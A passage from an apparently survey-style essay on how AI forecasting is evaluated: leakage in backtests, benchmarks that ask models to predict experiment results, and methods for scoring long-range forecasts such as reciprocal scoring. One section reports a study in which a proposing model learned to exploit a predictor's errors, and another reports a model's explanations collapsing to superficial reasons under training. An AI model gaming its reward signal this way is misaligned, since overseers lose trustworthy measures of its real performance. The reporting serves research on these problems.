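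Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reliably expose this leak. When models trained for extended reasoning wrote out their thinking under the instruction, 98.8% of their explanations contained no later facts. But the gap between these models' scores on the two sets of questions was 0.097, larger than the 0.067 gap for the other models.

The period researchers can safely use is also getting shorter, because cutoffs have moved closer to release dates and new models replace old ones sooner. This leaves fewer events to ask about and allows only short-range forecasts. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) addresses this with a program that can write and resolve new questions for any past date, so researchers can keep testing models on events after their cutoffs. If developers began updating their models continuously, backtesting might become impossible.

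### Betting on one version of the future

A backtest without leaks can still rank the wrong forecaster first. Suppose it is September 2024 and a system has to forecast dozens of US policy decisions for 2025, many of which depend on who wins the presidential election in November. An honest forecaster averages over both results, while a gambler treats one result as certain and forecasts everything else accordingly.

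Paleka and colleagues reduce this to a hidden coin toss. Every coin in a long series has a two-thirds chance of heads if the hidden coin lands heads, and a one-third chance if it lands tails. Before anyone sees a result, the correct forecast for each coin is 50%. The table shows expected Brier scores, which give the same ranking as the logarithmic score used in the paper.

| Forecast of heads for every coin | Hidden coin lands heads | Hidden coin lands tails | Average |
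|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.278 |
| 1/2 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The honest forecaster has the best average but will almost certainly lose to one of the gamblers in a long series. A larger dataset does not solve the problem, because adding more coins from the same series makes it even more likely that one of the gamblers wins.

It is unclear whether language models gamble in this way. Even if none does so deliberately, a leaderboard with many models will probably include some whose biases happen to match what occurred. Live contests have the same weakness if all their questions come from one period. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods and having the model forecast as if from different dates. Changing only the resolution dates is not enough, because a model forecasting as if from September 2024 would still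 face the same election.

### Keeping later facts out

Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *OracleProto*, combined several safeguards so that researchers could reuse resolved questions. A question enters a model's test only if

model's knowledge cutoff ≤ search cutoff < resolution date.

The search cutoff is the day before the question resolves. The model writes its own search queries, but the testing program adds a date limit that the model cannot change. A second model reads each result and removes any that mentions an event after the cutoff, even a planned or predicted one. This second model is not given the question or the answer, because a filter with access to the answer might also remove legitimate evidence for it.

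The main test ran 27 configurations of 15 models three times on each of 300 questions that resolved between March and September 2026. The models chose from fixed options instead of stating probabilities, so the test did not measure calibration. They scored between 57.7 and 68.7 on a scale from 0 to 100, where random guessing would score about 34. In a separate experiment, four models answered the same questions under three conditions.

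| Model | No search | Date limit and content filter | Date limit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 45.5 | 56.1 | 72.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41.5 | 58.1 | 73.2 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 42.2 | 60.8 | 73.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 41.1 | 58.9 | 72.0 |

Without the content filter, scores were 13 to 16 points higher, a bigger difference than the 11 points between the best and worst configurations in the main test. A weak model whose search returns leaked information could therefore outrank a strong model whose search does not. But leakage does not account for the whole difference, because the filter removed nearly 60% of the results, including harmless schedules and predictions. In one case it rejected a page from September 2025 as later than an April 2026 cutoff.

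Ma and colleagues had another model check 10,000 of the results that the filter had kept in the main test. It found later facts in 137 of them, or 1.37%. People confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in a sample of 1,000 results that the model had passed. The four models in the table had kept about seven results per attempt in that test, so at that rate up to one attempt in ten could have included a later fact, though not necessarily one that gave away the answer.

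The rule about dates also fails if the news comes out before the official resolution. One question asked for the top three in the 2026 Monaco Grand Prix and was recorded as resolving on 8 June, but the search limit allowed a race report published on 7 June. One configuration of GPT-5.3 Codex found the report and got all three attempts right, while another did not search and got all three wrong.

OracleProto removes most later facts from what a model reads and reduces the risk that the outcome was in the model's training data, as far as the recorded cutoffs are accurate. It does not fix the "wuhan" problem, because it still uses a present-day search service to choose the pages. It also keeps questions whose wording gives away the answer.

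A fixed archive gives researchers more control. In *Hindcast*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) let models search an archive of 18 million Reddit posts and comments, but only those written before each question's simulated date. Nobody can update the stored posts, and no commercial search engine ranks them. Limiting the search doesn't remove what a model learned in training, so the team used models older than the test period.

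Access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models, but the choice of questions probably favoured this result. Ye and colleagues kept only questions with strong evidence in the archive, and they judged the evidence partly by how well it supported the actual outcome. A live forecaster cannot select questions this way.

ForecastGym's recordings also preserve the search service's original choice of pages, which removes the ranking problem. Researchers must start collecting before the events happen, but later models can forecast from the same evidence. Storing old pages without recording that choice may not be enough. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of engineering work, used a search service limited to old snapshots and found that the service still slightly favoured research papers and software that became prominent later.

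### When a backtest can replace a live test

A backtest can stand in for a live test if the forecaster faces the same uncertainty and has only the information that was available at the time. The questions should date from before the outcomes were known, and researchers should not have used the outcomes to decide which questions to keep. The model should have been released before the questions opened, and the evidence should be saved search results from that time. To rank forecasters, researchers also need several periods that do not all depend on the same major event.

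ForecastGym's first release meets all of these conditions except the last. Its 150 questions come from a single two-week period, and 109 of them are about sports and culture. The four models released before the questions opened had Brier scores between 0.217 and 0.244 on their final forecasts, compared with 0.176 for the market. The replay tests how well a model uses evidence that another system has collected, not how well it would have searched for itself.

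If nobody recorded the evidence at the time, researchers can still look for signs of leakage. They can ask a model the questions without giving it any documents. No model in ForecastGym beat a constant forecast of 50% under this condition, so a much better result on similarly uncertain questions would suggest that the model remembered the outcomes. Researchers can also compare the forecasts with market prices from the same date. In OWE-Bench, a model matched the market on 150 questions when it read old snapshots, but beat it by 0.052 Brier points when the only safeguard was a date filter. A lead that disappears under stricter controls probably came from information published after the forecast date. Passing these checks does not prove that a backtest is free of leakage.

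A less strict backtest may be enough to compare two versions of a system if both have the same cutoff and read the same stored pages, because any leak is then available to both. One version may still exploit the leak more than the other, as happened with the two configurations of Codex in the Monaco example. Claims that AI matches the best human forecasters need stronger evidence. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review from around May 2026, noted that most such claims relied on backtests whose results large live tests had not reliably reproduced.

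## Predicting experiment results as a test of research judgment

Backtests rely on past events, but researchers can create new questions by running experiments. They may never agree on whether a research plan is good, but they can test a prediction that one training method will outscore another by running both, sometimes within hours. A prediction recorded before the run is a forecast that resolves later. If nobody has run the experiment before, its result can't be in a model's training data or a search index.

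### Which of two ideas will score higher

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark of this kind. Each question gives a research goal and two methods, and the forecaster predicts which method did better on most of the benchmarks in the paper that compared them. A language model extracted the methods and results from conference papers, and students checked the test questions against those papers. The share of wrong labels they found fell from 11% to 2.5% over four rounds. This process left 1,585 verified pairs, each with at least one method that appeared after GPT-4.1's training data ended in June 2024.

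The forecasting system combined GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on 6,000 earlier pairs, with a program that found and summarised related papers from before June 2024. The table shows how often the system picked the winner. Human experts judged only the 45 pairs in the second row, all about language-model research.

| Test set | Pairs | System | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All verified pairs | 1,585 | 77.0% | – |
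| Pairs given to experts | 45 | 64.4% | 48.9% |
| Unpublished ideas | 33 | 63.6% | – |

Language models often favour whichever option they read first, so Wen and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders and counted an answer as right only if the system picked the winner both times. Guessing separately for each order would score 25% on average, while guessing once per pair and keeping that answer would score 50%. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored 51.9% with the same literature search. Wen and colleagues call this no better than guessing, but GPT-4.1 may still have had some skill, because a model that contradicted itself on a fifth of the pairs and was right on 65% of the rest would score 52%.

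The 25 experts worked in groups of five, one group for each of five topics, and spent about nine minutes on each answer. The majority view was right on 22 of the 45 pairs, and the system was right on 29. Choosing the best expert on each topic with hindsight gives 27 correct answers. With only 45 pairs, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, so luck could explain much of the system's lead. The experts also showed little consensus, agreeing with their own group's majority 75% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if all five had answered by tossing coins.

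Testing on the unpublished ideas guards against the system having memorised the results from papers. For an earlier study, researchers had carried out 35 ideas, about half from a language model and the rest from human experts, spending an average of 103 hours on each. None had appeared online. Wen and colleagues paired each idea with the baseline it was meant to beat and dropped the ties. The system got 21 of the remaining 33 pairs right, and random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time. If most of the new ideas failed, always picking the baseline might also do well.

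Researchers tend to publish a method when it beats older ones, so a forecaster could do well on published results by spotting which idea was the paper's own. Wen and colleagues found that their system's accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea had won. They also had a language model suggest other shortcuts, such as preferring more specialised ideas, and tested 289 of them. On average, the system was right on 81.3% of pairs where the shortcut pointed to the winner and 68.5% where it did not. These shortcuts seem to help the system but don't seem to account for most of its accuracy.

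In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built a larger set of 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 leaderboards, each of which ranks methods on a single benchmark. After training on most of these pairs, Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, got 77.1% of the 869 test pairs right, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. The test was fairly easy because it left out the pairs with the closest scores and its ideas came from the same years as the training ideas. On 705 newer pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis, the trained model lost its advantage, scoring 45.7% to GPT-5's 46.0%.

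Mule and colleagues also trained versions that had to explain their choices. One scored 67.5% on the test pairs from Wen and colleagues, the best result of any version. During training, however, its explanations often shrank to superficial remarks, such as that one idea was "more recent", although the descriptions gave no dates. The training rewarded correct picks, and the model could make them without giving a good reason.

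### Predicting the size of a change

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (October 2026), Bansal, Pareja and colleagues asked models to predict an experiment's score rather than just pick a winner, because a predicted score also shows how large an improvement the model expects. Three models proposed and carried out 288 changes to programs for eight past data-science competitions. Half the changes were meant to improve the score and half to worsen it, which probably made the direction easier to predict than if all the changes had been meant to improve it. Five models then saw the existing program, its score, the idea and the new code, and predicted the new score.

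The table covers the 269 changes with usable results. R² is the share of variation explained by a straight line relating predicted to actual changes. The slope is how much the predicted change rises, on average, for each unit of actual change.

| Model | R² | Slope | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% |
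| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% |

These averages hide large differences between tasks. Opus had an R² of 0.94 when the task was to classify toxic comments but 0.39 when it was to identify dog breeds.

Bansal and colleagues conclude from the slopes that every model underestimates large changes. This is true, but an ideal forecaster with incomplete information would do the same. A forecaster who cannot tell which ideas will have a big effect should predict moderate changes, and the big effects will then exceed the predictions. The test of whether the predictions were too timid is how much the actual change rose with the predicted one. That slope is R² divided by the slope in the table. For Opus it is 0.49/0.61 ≈ 0.80, so when Opus predicted a change one unit larger, the actual change was only 0.8 units larger on average. For the other models the slope is between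 0.62 and 0.72. Because all these slopes are below 1, the predictions were too extreme by this measure.

An experiment's result can also depend on who writes the code. In a separate check, two models each implemented the same 66 ideas, and 58 of the ideas gave nearly the same result both times. The exceptions included vague ideas that left important choices open and so had no well-defined result.

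### The limit set by reruns

Training a model involves random choices, such as its starting weights and the order of the data. Researchers who repeat an experiment with new random choices usually get a slightly different score. A description of the experiment does not determine which score will come up, so no forecaster working from it can be right every time.

Suppose three reruns of an experiment score 80, 82 and 84. The best single prediction is 82, which misses by 1.33 points on average. More generally, if an experiment's scores have mean μ and variance σ², a forecast f has an expected squared error of

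(f − μ)² + σ².

Skill can reduce only the first term. The expected Brier score splits in the same way. Rerunning the experiment lets us estimate σ², and therefore the smallest error any forecaster could achieve.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) made this estimate in *TasteVal*, a test of research skill in which a model or a human expert designs a series of experiments on an AI research problem and a separate coding agent carries them out. For the prediction test, they took 1,173 of these experiments from four tasks. Each forecaster read the experiment's description and the results of earlier experiments in the same series, then predicted the score. Jaffe and Sherburn divided each error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the series, so an error of one point counts as 0.5 if scores had typically moved by two points. They capped each error at 2.

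To estimate the lowest achievable error, the researchers repeated 24 experiments nine times each. From the spread of the scores, they calculated that a forecaster who knew every experiment's true average would still have an error of 0.211. Predicting that the score would equal the previous one gave an error of 0.608, and predicting the best score so far gave 0.561. The best models closed about half the gap between 0.608 and 0.211, which corresponds to an error of about 0.41. If the lowest achievable error were assumed to be zero, the same models would seem to have closed only a third of the gap.

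The real floor is probably higher, because the reruns varied the training and scoring but not the code, and the coding agent could have implemented the same description in several reasonable ways. Researchers can lower the floor by asking for predictions of the average of several runs. The average of nine independent runs varies a third as much as a single run, but takes nine times as much computing.

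Noise limits comparisons between two ideas as well. Suppose one method is better on average by one standard deviation of a single run, with normally distributed noise. If researchers run each method once, the better one wins only 76% of the time, so even a forecaster who knows which is better will be right only 76% of the time. Wen and colleagues reduced this problem by taking the majority result over at least three benchmarks. Without reruns, though, nobody can tell how close their system's 77% accuracy is to the highest possible.

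*ArchitectureIQ* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by keeping only questions with a stable answer. Each of its 500 questions describes an artificial dataset and three ways to train a model on it, one of which performed best across ten random seeds. The best models answered about 76% correctly, compared with 33% for guessing. Ten human researchers answered 50 of the questions and averaged 51%; the best scored 66%.

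Much of this success may come from rules of thumb about which methods usually work. A simple statistical model, fitted to 87 features of similar questions, scored 74.2%. Ren and colleagues also changed the dataset while keeping the three training methods the same. The language models rarely changed their answers, and when the new dataset produced a different winner, their accuracy fell to between 46% and 50%.

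### Forecasts about a model's own experiments

In these tests, someone else chose the questions, but researchers also have to decide which questions to ask. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models seven recent papers on language models and had them propose small follow-up experiments. Each model worked once alone and once as a team of several copies. Each time, it proposed five experiments per paper, set a threshold that each result had to pass, stated the probability of passing and ranked the experiments from most to least worth pursuing. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last.

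The forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.192. A baseline that used the other papers' observed pass rate as the forecast for every experiment scored 0.240, so the models had some skill. A fresh copy of the same model, which was given only the paper and the five proposals, did almost as well. The difference was 0.006, with a 95% interval that included zero, so the proposing model's own reading and literature search gave it no measurable advantage in forecasting.

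Scores from different models are hard to compare here because each model set its own thresholds. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.120 on its own experiments and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.222, but only 20% of Astra's experiments passed, compared with 55% of Fable's. Predicting the pass rate every time would have scored 0.16 on Astra's experiments and 0.25 on Fable's, so much of Astra's lead came from setting thresholds that its experiments usually failed to meet.

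An experiment can also be informative without passing its threshold, or pass with inconclusive evidence. In four cases, models proposed nearly the same test of whether a system's own errors do more harm than random ones. The three proposals that required a difference of five percentage points passed and the one that required eight failed, but the reviewers, who were themselves language models, thought all four results supported the idea. Overall, the reviewers found the evidence informative in half of the sound experiments that failed and inconclusive in a fifth of those that passed.

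The rankings were less impressive than the forecasts. In 38% of cases, a model's first choice was the experiment that three auditing models valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. Choosing the experiment the model had written first worked about as well. The models tended to write obvious experiments first and then rank them highly, and their first choices passed more often than their last choices (47% against 29%). Language models that had seen the results made all the judgments of value, and no human researchers took part for comparison, so Kanke's study measures taste only as judged by those models.

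### Letting predictions choose the experiments

Predictions can be useful even when they are far from perfect. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, had a language model predict which of an agent's many candidate solutions was worth running. This raised the agent's average score on machine-learning research tasks from 0.684 to 0.711. When the predictor could also run small pilot experiments, the score rose to 0.729.

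A predictor becomes less reliable when another model is trained to get high predictions from it. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose changes to the way language models are built. Running every proposal would have cost too much, so they had GPT-6 Sol predict each proposal's gain using 100 records of real experiments, and rewarded the proposing model based on those predictions. The predictor ranked pairs of proposals correctly 72% of the time early in training but only 37% of the time by the end, which is worse than guessing.

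This happened because the proposing model had learned to exploit the predictor's mistakes. For example, the predictor wrongly predicted that a particular change to the training algorithm would help one family of models, when it actually harmed them. The share of proposals for that family that used the change grew from 30% to 79%. In another version, Lin and colleagues periodically ran the proposals with the highest predicted gains and gave the predictor the results. The predictor's accuracy then stayed above 60%, and the share of proposals with the harmful change fell to 8%. A predictor's accuracy on past experiments is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy once a model optimises against it.

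### Citations and later research directions

Some research has no single score to predict, so researchers have looked for other signals that become available later, though each can reward the wrong thing.

| Signal | What it can reward wrongly |
|---|---|
| Winning on a benchmark | Gains on a test that measures the wrong thing |
| Predicting a score accurately | Choosing experiments with obvious results |
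| Passing a threshold the proposer set | Setting an easy threshold |
| Later citations | Fashionable topics and early publicity |
| Similarity to later papers | Conventional ideas |

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained models to pick the more cited of two papers from their titles, abstracts and dates. They drew about 720,000 pairs from 2.1 million papers. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, and one had many more citations than the other. The best model reached 82.7% accuracy on a test set from the same period as the training data, up from 69.7% before training. It reached 83.1% on papers published in 2025, after the training period. Accuracy also improved on pairs matched by author and institution, so the model was not simply recognising famous names.

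The same model, without further training, chose the paper with better peer-review scores in 88.5% of pairs and the one with more online attention in 86.3%. Tong and colleagues take this as evidence that it learned something general about scientific value. It could equally have learned what attracts attention, which would help it predict citations, review scores and online attention. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that citations are an imperfect signal and that some important papers receive few at first. A flawed paper can also collect many citations from researchers who correct it.

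They then used a model trained on citations to reward another model for the ideas it proposed. Three other language models picked the trained model's ideas over the untrained version's about 80% of the time, but nobody carried the ideas out. That step matters because, as Kanke notes, an earlier study found that ideas from language models looked better than human ones, but the advantage disappeared when researchers carried them out.

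*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared models' research proposals with what the research community did next. Six models wrote proposals in four areas of AI research using only papers published through 2025. Another model checked whether the proposals shared a problem, motivation, approach or research plan with papers from January to August 2026. The proposals resembled the 2026 papers about 26% as much as those papers resembled one another in the literature they cited, and 18% as much in their ideas. They matched the 2026 papers much more often on problems and motivations than on approaches and plans.

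But proposals that matched more human ideas were not necessarily better. Eleven human reviewers rated a sample of proposals and human papers without being told which was which. Llama 4 Scout, whose proposals matched the most human ideas, received the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose proposals had among the fewest matches, received the highest rating of any model, 46.9, close to the human papers' 49.5.

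Zhong and colleagues argue that the proposals without a human counterpart were weak ideas rather than overlooked opportunities. Reviewers gave them a lower chance of success than the proposals with a match (46.6 against 54.2), but the overall ratings were nearly equal (37.9 and 39.2). The reviewers also recognised 86% of the model proposals as AI-generated, which may have affected their ratings, and their estimates of success were forecasts that nobody had checked. A community's later papers show what it chose to do, perhaps because of funding or fashion, but can't show what would have happened if it had tried something else.

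### Whether an experiment was worth running

If models choose the experiments they are scored on, they can improve their scores by choosing ones with predictable results, even though an experiment is most informative when its result is uncertain. A calibrated forecaster who gives a result a 95% chance expects a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05, while one who gives it 50% expects 0.25. Asking every forecaster about the same experiments removes this incentive, but then the test no longer measures how well they choose experiments.

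Good predictions help a researcher spend a limited budget well, since there is less reason to run an experiment whose result is already clear. But they do not show how much a result would matter. Two experiments can have equally uncertain results even if one would settle an important question and the other would only determine a minor setting.

An accurate prediction also doesn't show that the experiment measured the right thing. Even if a company could predict its next model's honesty scores perfectly, those scores would still be only a proxy for honesty in real use. Jaffe and Sherburn tested something closer to this problem by hiding the scoring method on four TasteVal tasks, so that models had to devise their own measures of progress. They tested two models, whose computing efficiency relative to human experts who had seen the scoring fell by half or more, though with only four tasks the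 drop was not statistically significant. Claude Opus 4.5 often built measures that predicted the real scores poorly.

A researcher also has to decide what a result supports, and a model that predicts scores well can still mistake a lucky run for an improvement. In the TasteVal transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts began by measuring how much scores varied between runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed.

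*SoundnessBench* (2026) tests this part of research judgment directly. It contains 1,099 research proposals without their results, and the task is to judge whether the planned experiments could test the hypothesis and support the intended conclusion. Running the experiments would not settle this, because it is a different question from whether the hypothesis is true. The benchmark instead relies on soundness scores from conference reviewers, who had read the full papers, including the results. Experts also labelled some of the proposals without seeing the results, but their labels, like the reviewers' scores, are opinions.

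## Questions that resolve decades away or never

Nobody can run an experiment to learn whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. Some questions never resolve, such as how many lives a policy would have saved if a government had adopted it. To score answers to such questions, researchers have to replace the outcome with something they can observe sooner. They have tried a forecaster's record on shorter-term questions, the answers of another skilled group, a trusted judge's later verdict, and the forecaster's next forecast.

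### Near-term accuracy as a credential

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. About half were superforecasters and the rest experts. Between June and October they worked on 172 questions, some due to resolve within about two years and others in 2100. They discussed the questions in teams, wrote their reasons and revised their forecasts. The institute offered prizes for accuracy and for persuasive reasoning.

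The table shows median forecasts for 2100, from the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and from a post that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute about the AI questions. A catastrophe means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people remain. The AI rows include only experts on AI.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
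|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. If one group had clearly done better on the questions that resolved early, its long-run estimates might have deserved more weight.

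By 2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, and the institute scored the forecasts on them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts did far better than a sample of the educated public. But as individuals they did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend.

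The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Across four questions about AI's progress in mathematics and other tests, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. One of those outcomes came in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had put the chance of this at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

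The institute then compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not consistently rate long-run risk higher or lower than the least accurate quarter did.

This result gives no reason to favour either the superforecasters' or the experts' estimates. Skill may still matter for long-run forecasting, because the early questions were unlikely to reveal a connection. Many concerned slow-moving trends or unlikely events that did not happen, so a forecaster could do well by predicting little change. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the people most worried about AI made unusually extreme long-range forecasts but not unusually extreme short-range ones. Someone who expects steady AI progress until a disaster in 2060 can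 make the same forecasts for 2024 as someone who expects no disaster, and then the 2024 results cannot show which of them is right.

The AI questions should arguably count for more when the subject is AI risk, which would favour the experts. But there were only four AI questions, and predicting a test score is a different task from predicting what a more capable system will do. The underestimate does seem persistent. Alexander reports that top forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it did.

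The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts put it at 9%. If he does not, their Brier scores will be 0.0001 and 0.0081, which barely separates the two groups. If he does, the scores will be 0.98 and 0.83, and both groups will look badly wrong. The institute also plans to compare accuracy in 2024 and 2030 with accuracy in 2050, which would directly test whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to longer ranges.

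### Predicting another group's answer

The tournament's organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so for questions beyond 2030 they used a method from *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021). In the method's basic form, organisers divide skilled forecasters into two groups that cannot communicate, and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. If forecasters expect the other group to work hard and answer honestly, their best guess at that group's median is their own best guess at the truth.

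A lot depends on that expectation. In an example from the paper, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each answer is stable once everyone has settled on it, because anyone who changed theirs would lose the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and that anyone who does it arrives at the same number, they can win only by doing it too.

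Karger and colleagues also give a more general model. Each forecaster spends effort e, forms a private estimate θᵢ of the true value θ, and submits a forecast f. The forecaster's satisfaction is

U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e),

where f̄ is the average of everyone's forecasts, α is how much the forecaster cares about the truth, π is the size of the prize and C(e) is the cost of the effort. The best forecast is a weighted average of what the forecaster expects the truth and the others' average to be:

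f = (α E[θ] + π E[f̄]) / (α + π).

If everyone's private estimates are right on average, a forecaster's own estimate is the best guess at both quantities, so the forecaster reports it honestly. A larger prize also gives forecasters more reason to work for a precise estimate.

In the same model, the scoring cannot detect an error that everyone shares. If all the private estimates of a death toll are 100,000 too low because everyone relied on the same flawed projections, each forecast falls by 100,000 and so does the average. The distance between them, and therefore the prize, stays the same.

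Rewarding forecasters for matching each other can even discourage someone from correcting a shared error. Suppose a forecaster believes the death toll will be 380,000, expects the others to say 280,000, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth. Her best forecast is then (380,000 + 3 × 280,000)/4 = 305,000, much closer to the figure she thinks is wrong. Karger and colleagues propose reducing this problem by recruiting people with strong records, whom others have less reason to suspect of bias. That works only if the record covers the kind of question being asked, and on AI progress the best forecasters have tended to err in the same direction.

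Private information is a similar problem because a forecaster gains nothing from an obscure fact that the other group will miss. Karger and colleagues propose large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The person who finds it still has to persuade enough teammates to move the median. Forecasters might also put in little effort or collude with a friend on the other team, so organisers would have to monitor the discussions and keep membership anonymous.

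The researchers first tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. In June 2021 they asked 1,284 online participants ten questions about the last day of the month, including the oil price, the temperature in New York and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. They told one group that the most accurate forecasters would win $100, and another that the money would go to those whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. A control group could win the same amount in a random draw. The table shows median errors in standard deviations from the control group's mean, and lower is better. The main measure uses each person's central forecast, and the second uses all five points of the range they gave.

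| Group | People | Main measure | Second measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid for accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Paid for matching the panel | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Random draw | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the main measure, people paid to match the panel were about as accurate as people paid for accuracy. On the second measure, they were slightly less accurate (p = 0.03). Both groups did better than the random draw. This is good evidence that the incentive makes people try. It is weaker evidence for questions that never resolve, because the superforecasters on the panel were competing for accuracy prizes. In the method's intended use, each group predicts another group that is also paid to predict.

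The second study came closer to that use. In summer 2020, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year, both as things stood and under 13 policies or bundles of policies. The teams could not communicate with each other, but their rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Together, they expected the most from a bundle of a federal mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which they estimated would prevent more than 40,000 deaths. They expected the least from a $20 billion vaccine prize.

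Nobody can check those estimates directly, because they concern policies the government did not adopt. But the forecast without a new policy did resolve. The combined median was 280,000 deaths in 2020, and the United States reported just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, and the country had reported almost 317,000 by the end of September. The 2020 toll was close to the forecasters' 75th percentile, so they had not ruled it out, but their median was too low by more than twice the number of lives they thought the best policy would save.

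A mistake about the total does not necessarily make the ranking wrong, because the same error could affect the forecasts with and without a policy. Karger and colleagues compared the ranking with later research and found partial agreement. Like the forecasters, a study of European regions found that bans on large gatherings had little effect. But several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. The forecasters had considered a stricter order than most American states imposed, so this comparison does not settle whether the ranking was right. The correlation of 0.83 shows that independent teams with similar skills and sources reach similar conclusions, but a mistake shared by the teams could also produce that agreement.

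In the existential risk tournament, forecasters gave their own probabilities and separately predicted what superforecasters and experts would answer. Those who predicted others' answers most accurately also gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. Among the top fifth of experts, only five people, the median was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all experts on AI.

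If skill at predicting others indicates skill at predicting the future, the lower estimates deserve more weight. Hadshar cautions, however, that superforecasters did better than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups predicted experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts a lot, so they may know one another's opinions. The 2025 follow-up further weakens the case for the lower estimates, because accuracy on resolved questions was not associated with lower estimates.

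### Forecasting a judge's verdict

Another approach is to name a trusted judge, ask forecasters to predict what the judge would conclude about each question after studying it, and then have the judge study only some of the questions. *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* (2019) describes a small trial of this with Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the claims in books, as the judge. She chose ten claims from a history of the industrial revolution, including the claim that Britain's legal climate before industrialisation favoured industry more than continental Europe's did.

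Van Nostrand spent three minutes on each of ten claims and made a first estimate of how likely it was to be true. Forecasters then predicted the estimate she would give after about 45 minutes of research. The organisers randomly chose eight of the claims for her to research, and she spent six hours on them. Because the forecasters did not know which claims she would judge, they had a reason to work on all of them. In principle, the organisers could collect forecasts on 100 claims and have her judge ten. Each forecast would then have a one-in-ten chance of earning anything, so the organisers would have to pay ten times as much per judged claim to give forecasters the same incentive as if she judged all 100.

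The 19 forecasters recruited through the organisers' networks predicted the judge's conclusions well. Their combined forecasts scored about as well as giving a 70% chance to an event that then happens. The judge's own three-minute estimates scored about as badly as giving such an event a 5% chance. A second group, recruited from an online platform for paid tasks, scored about as badly as those estimates, but its members were at a disadvantage because they did not know who the judge would be.

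To see whether the exercise was worth the money, the organisers calculated

benefit–cost ratio = (forecasters' value ÷ judge's value) / (forecasters' cost ÷ judge's cost),

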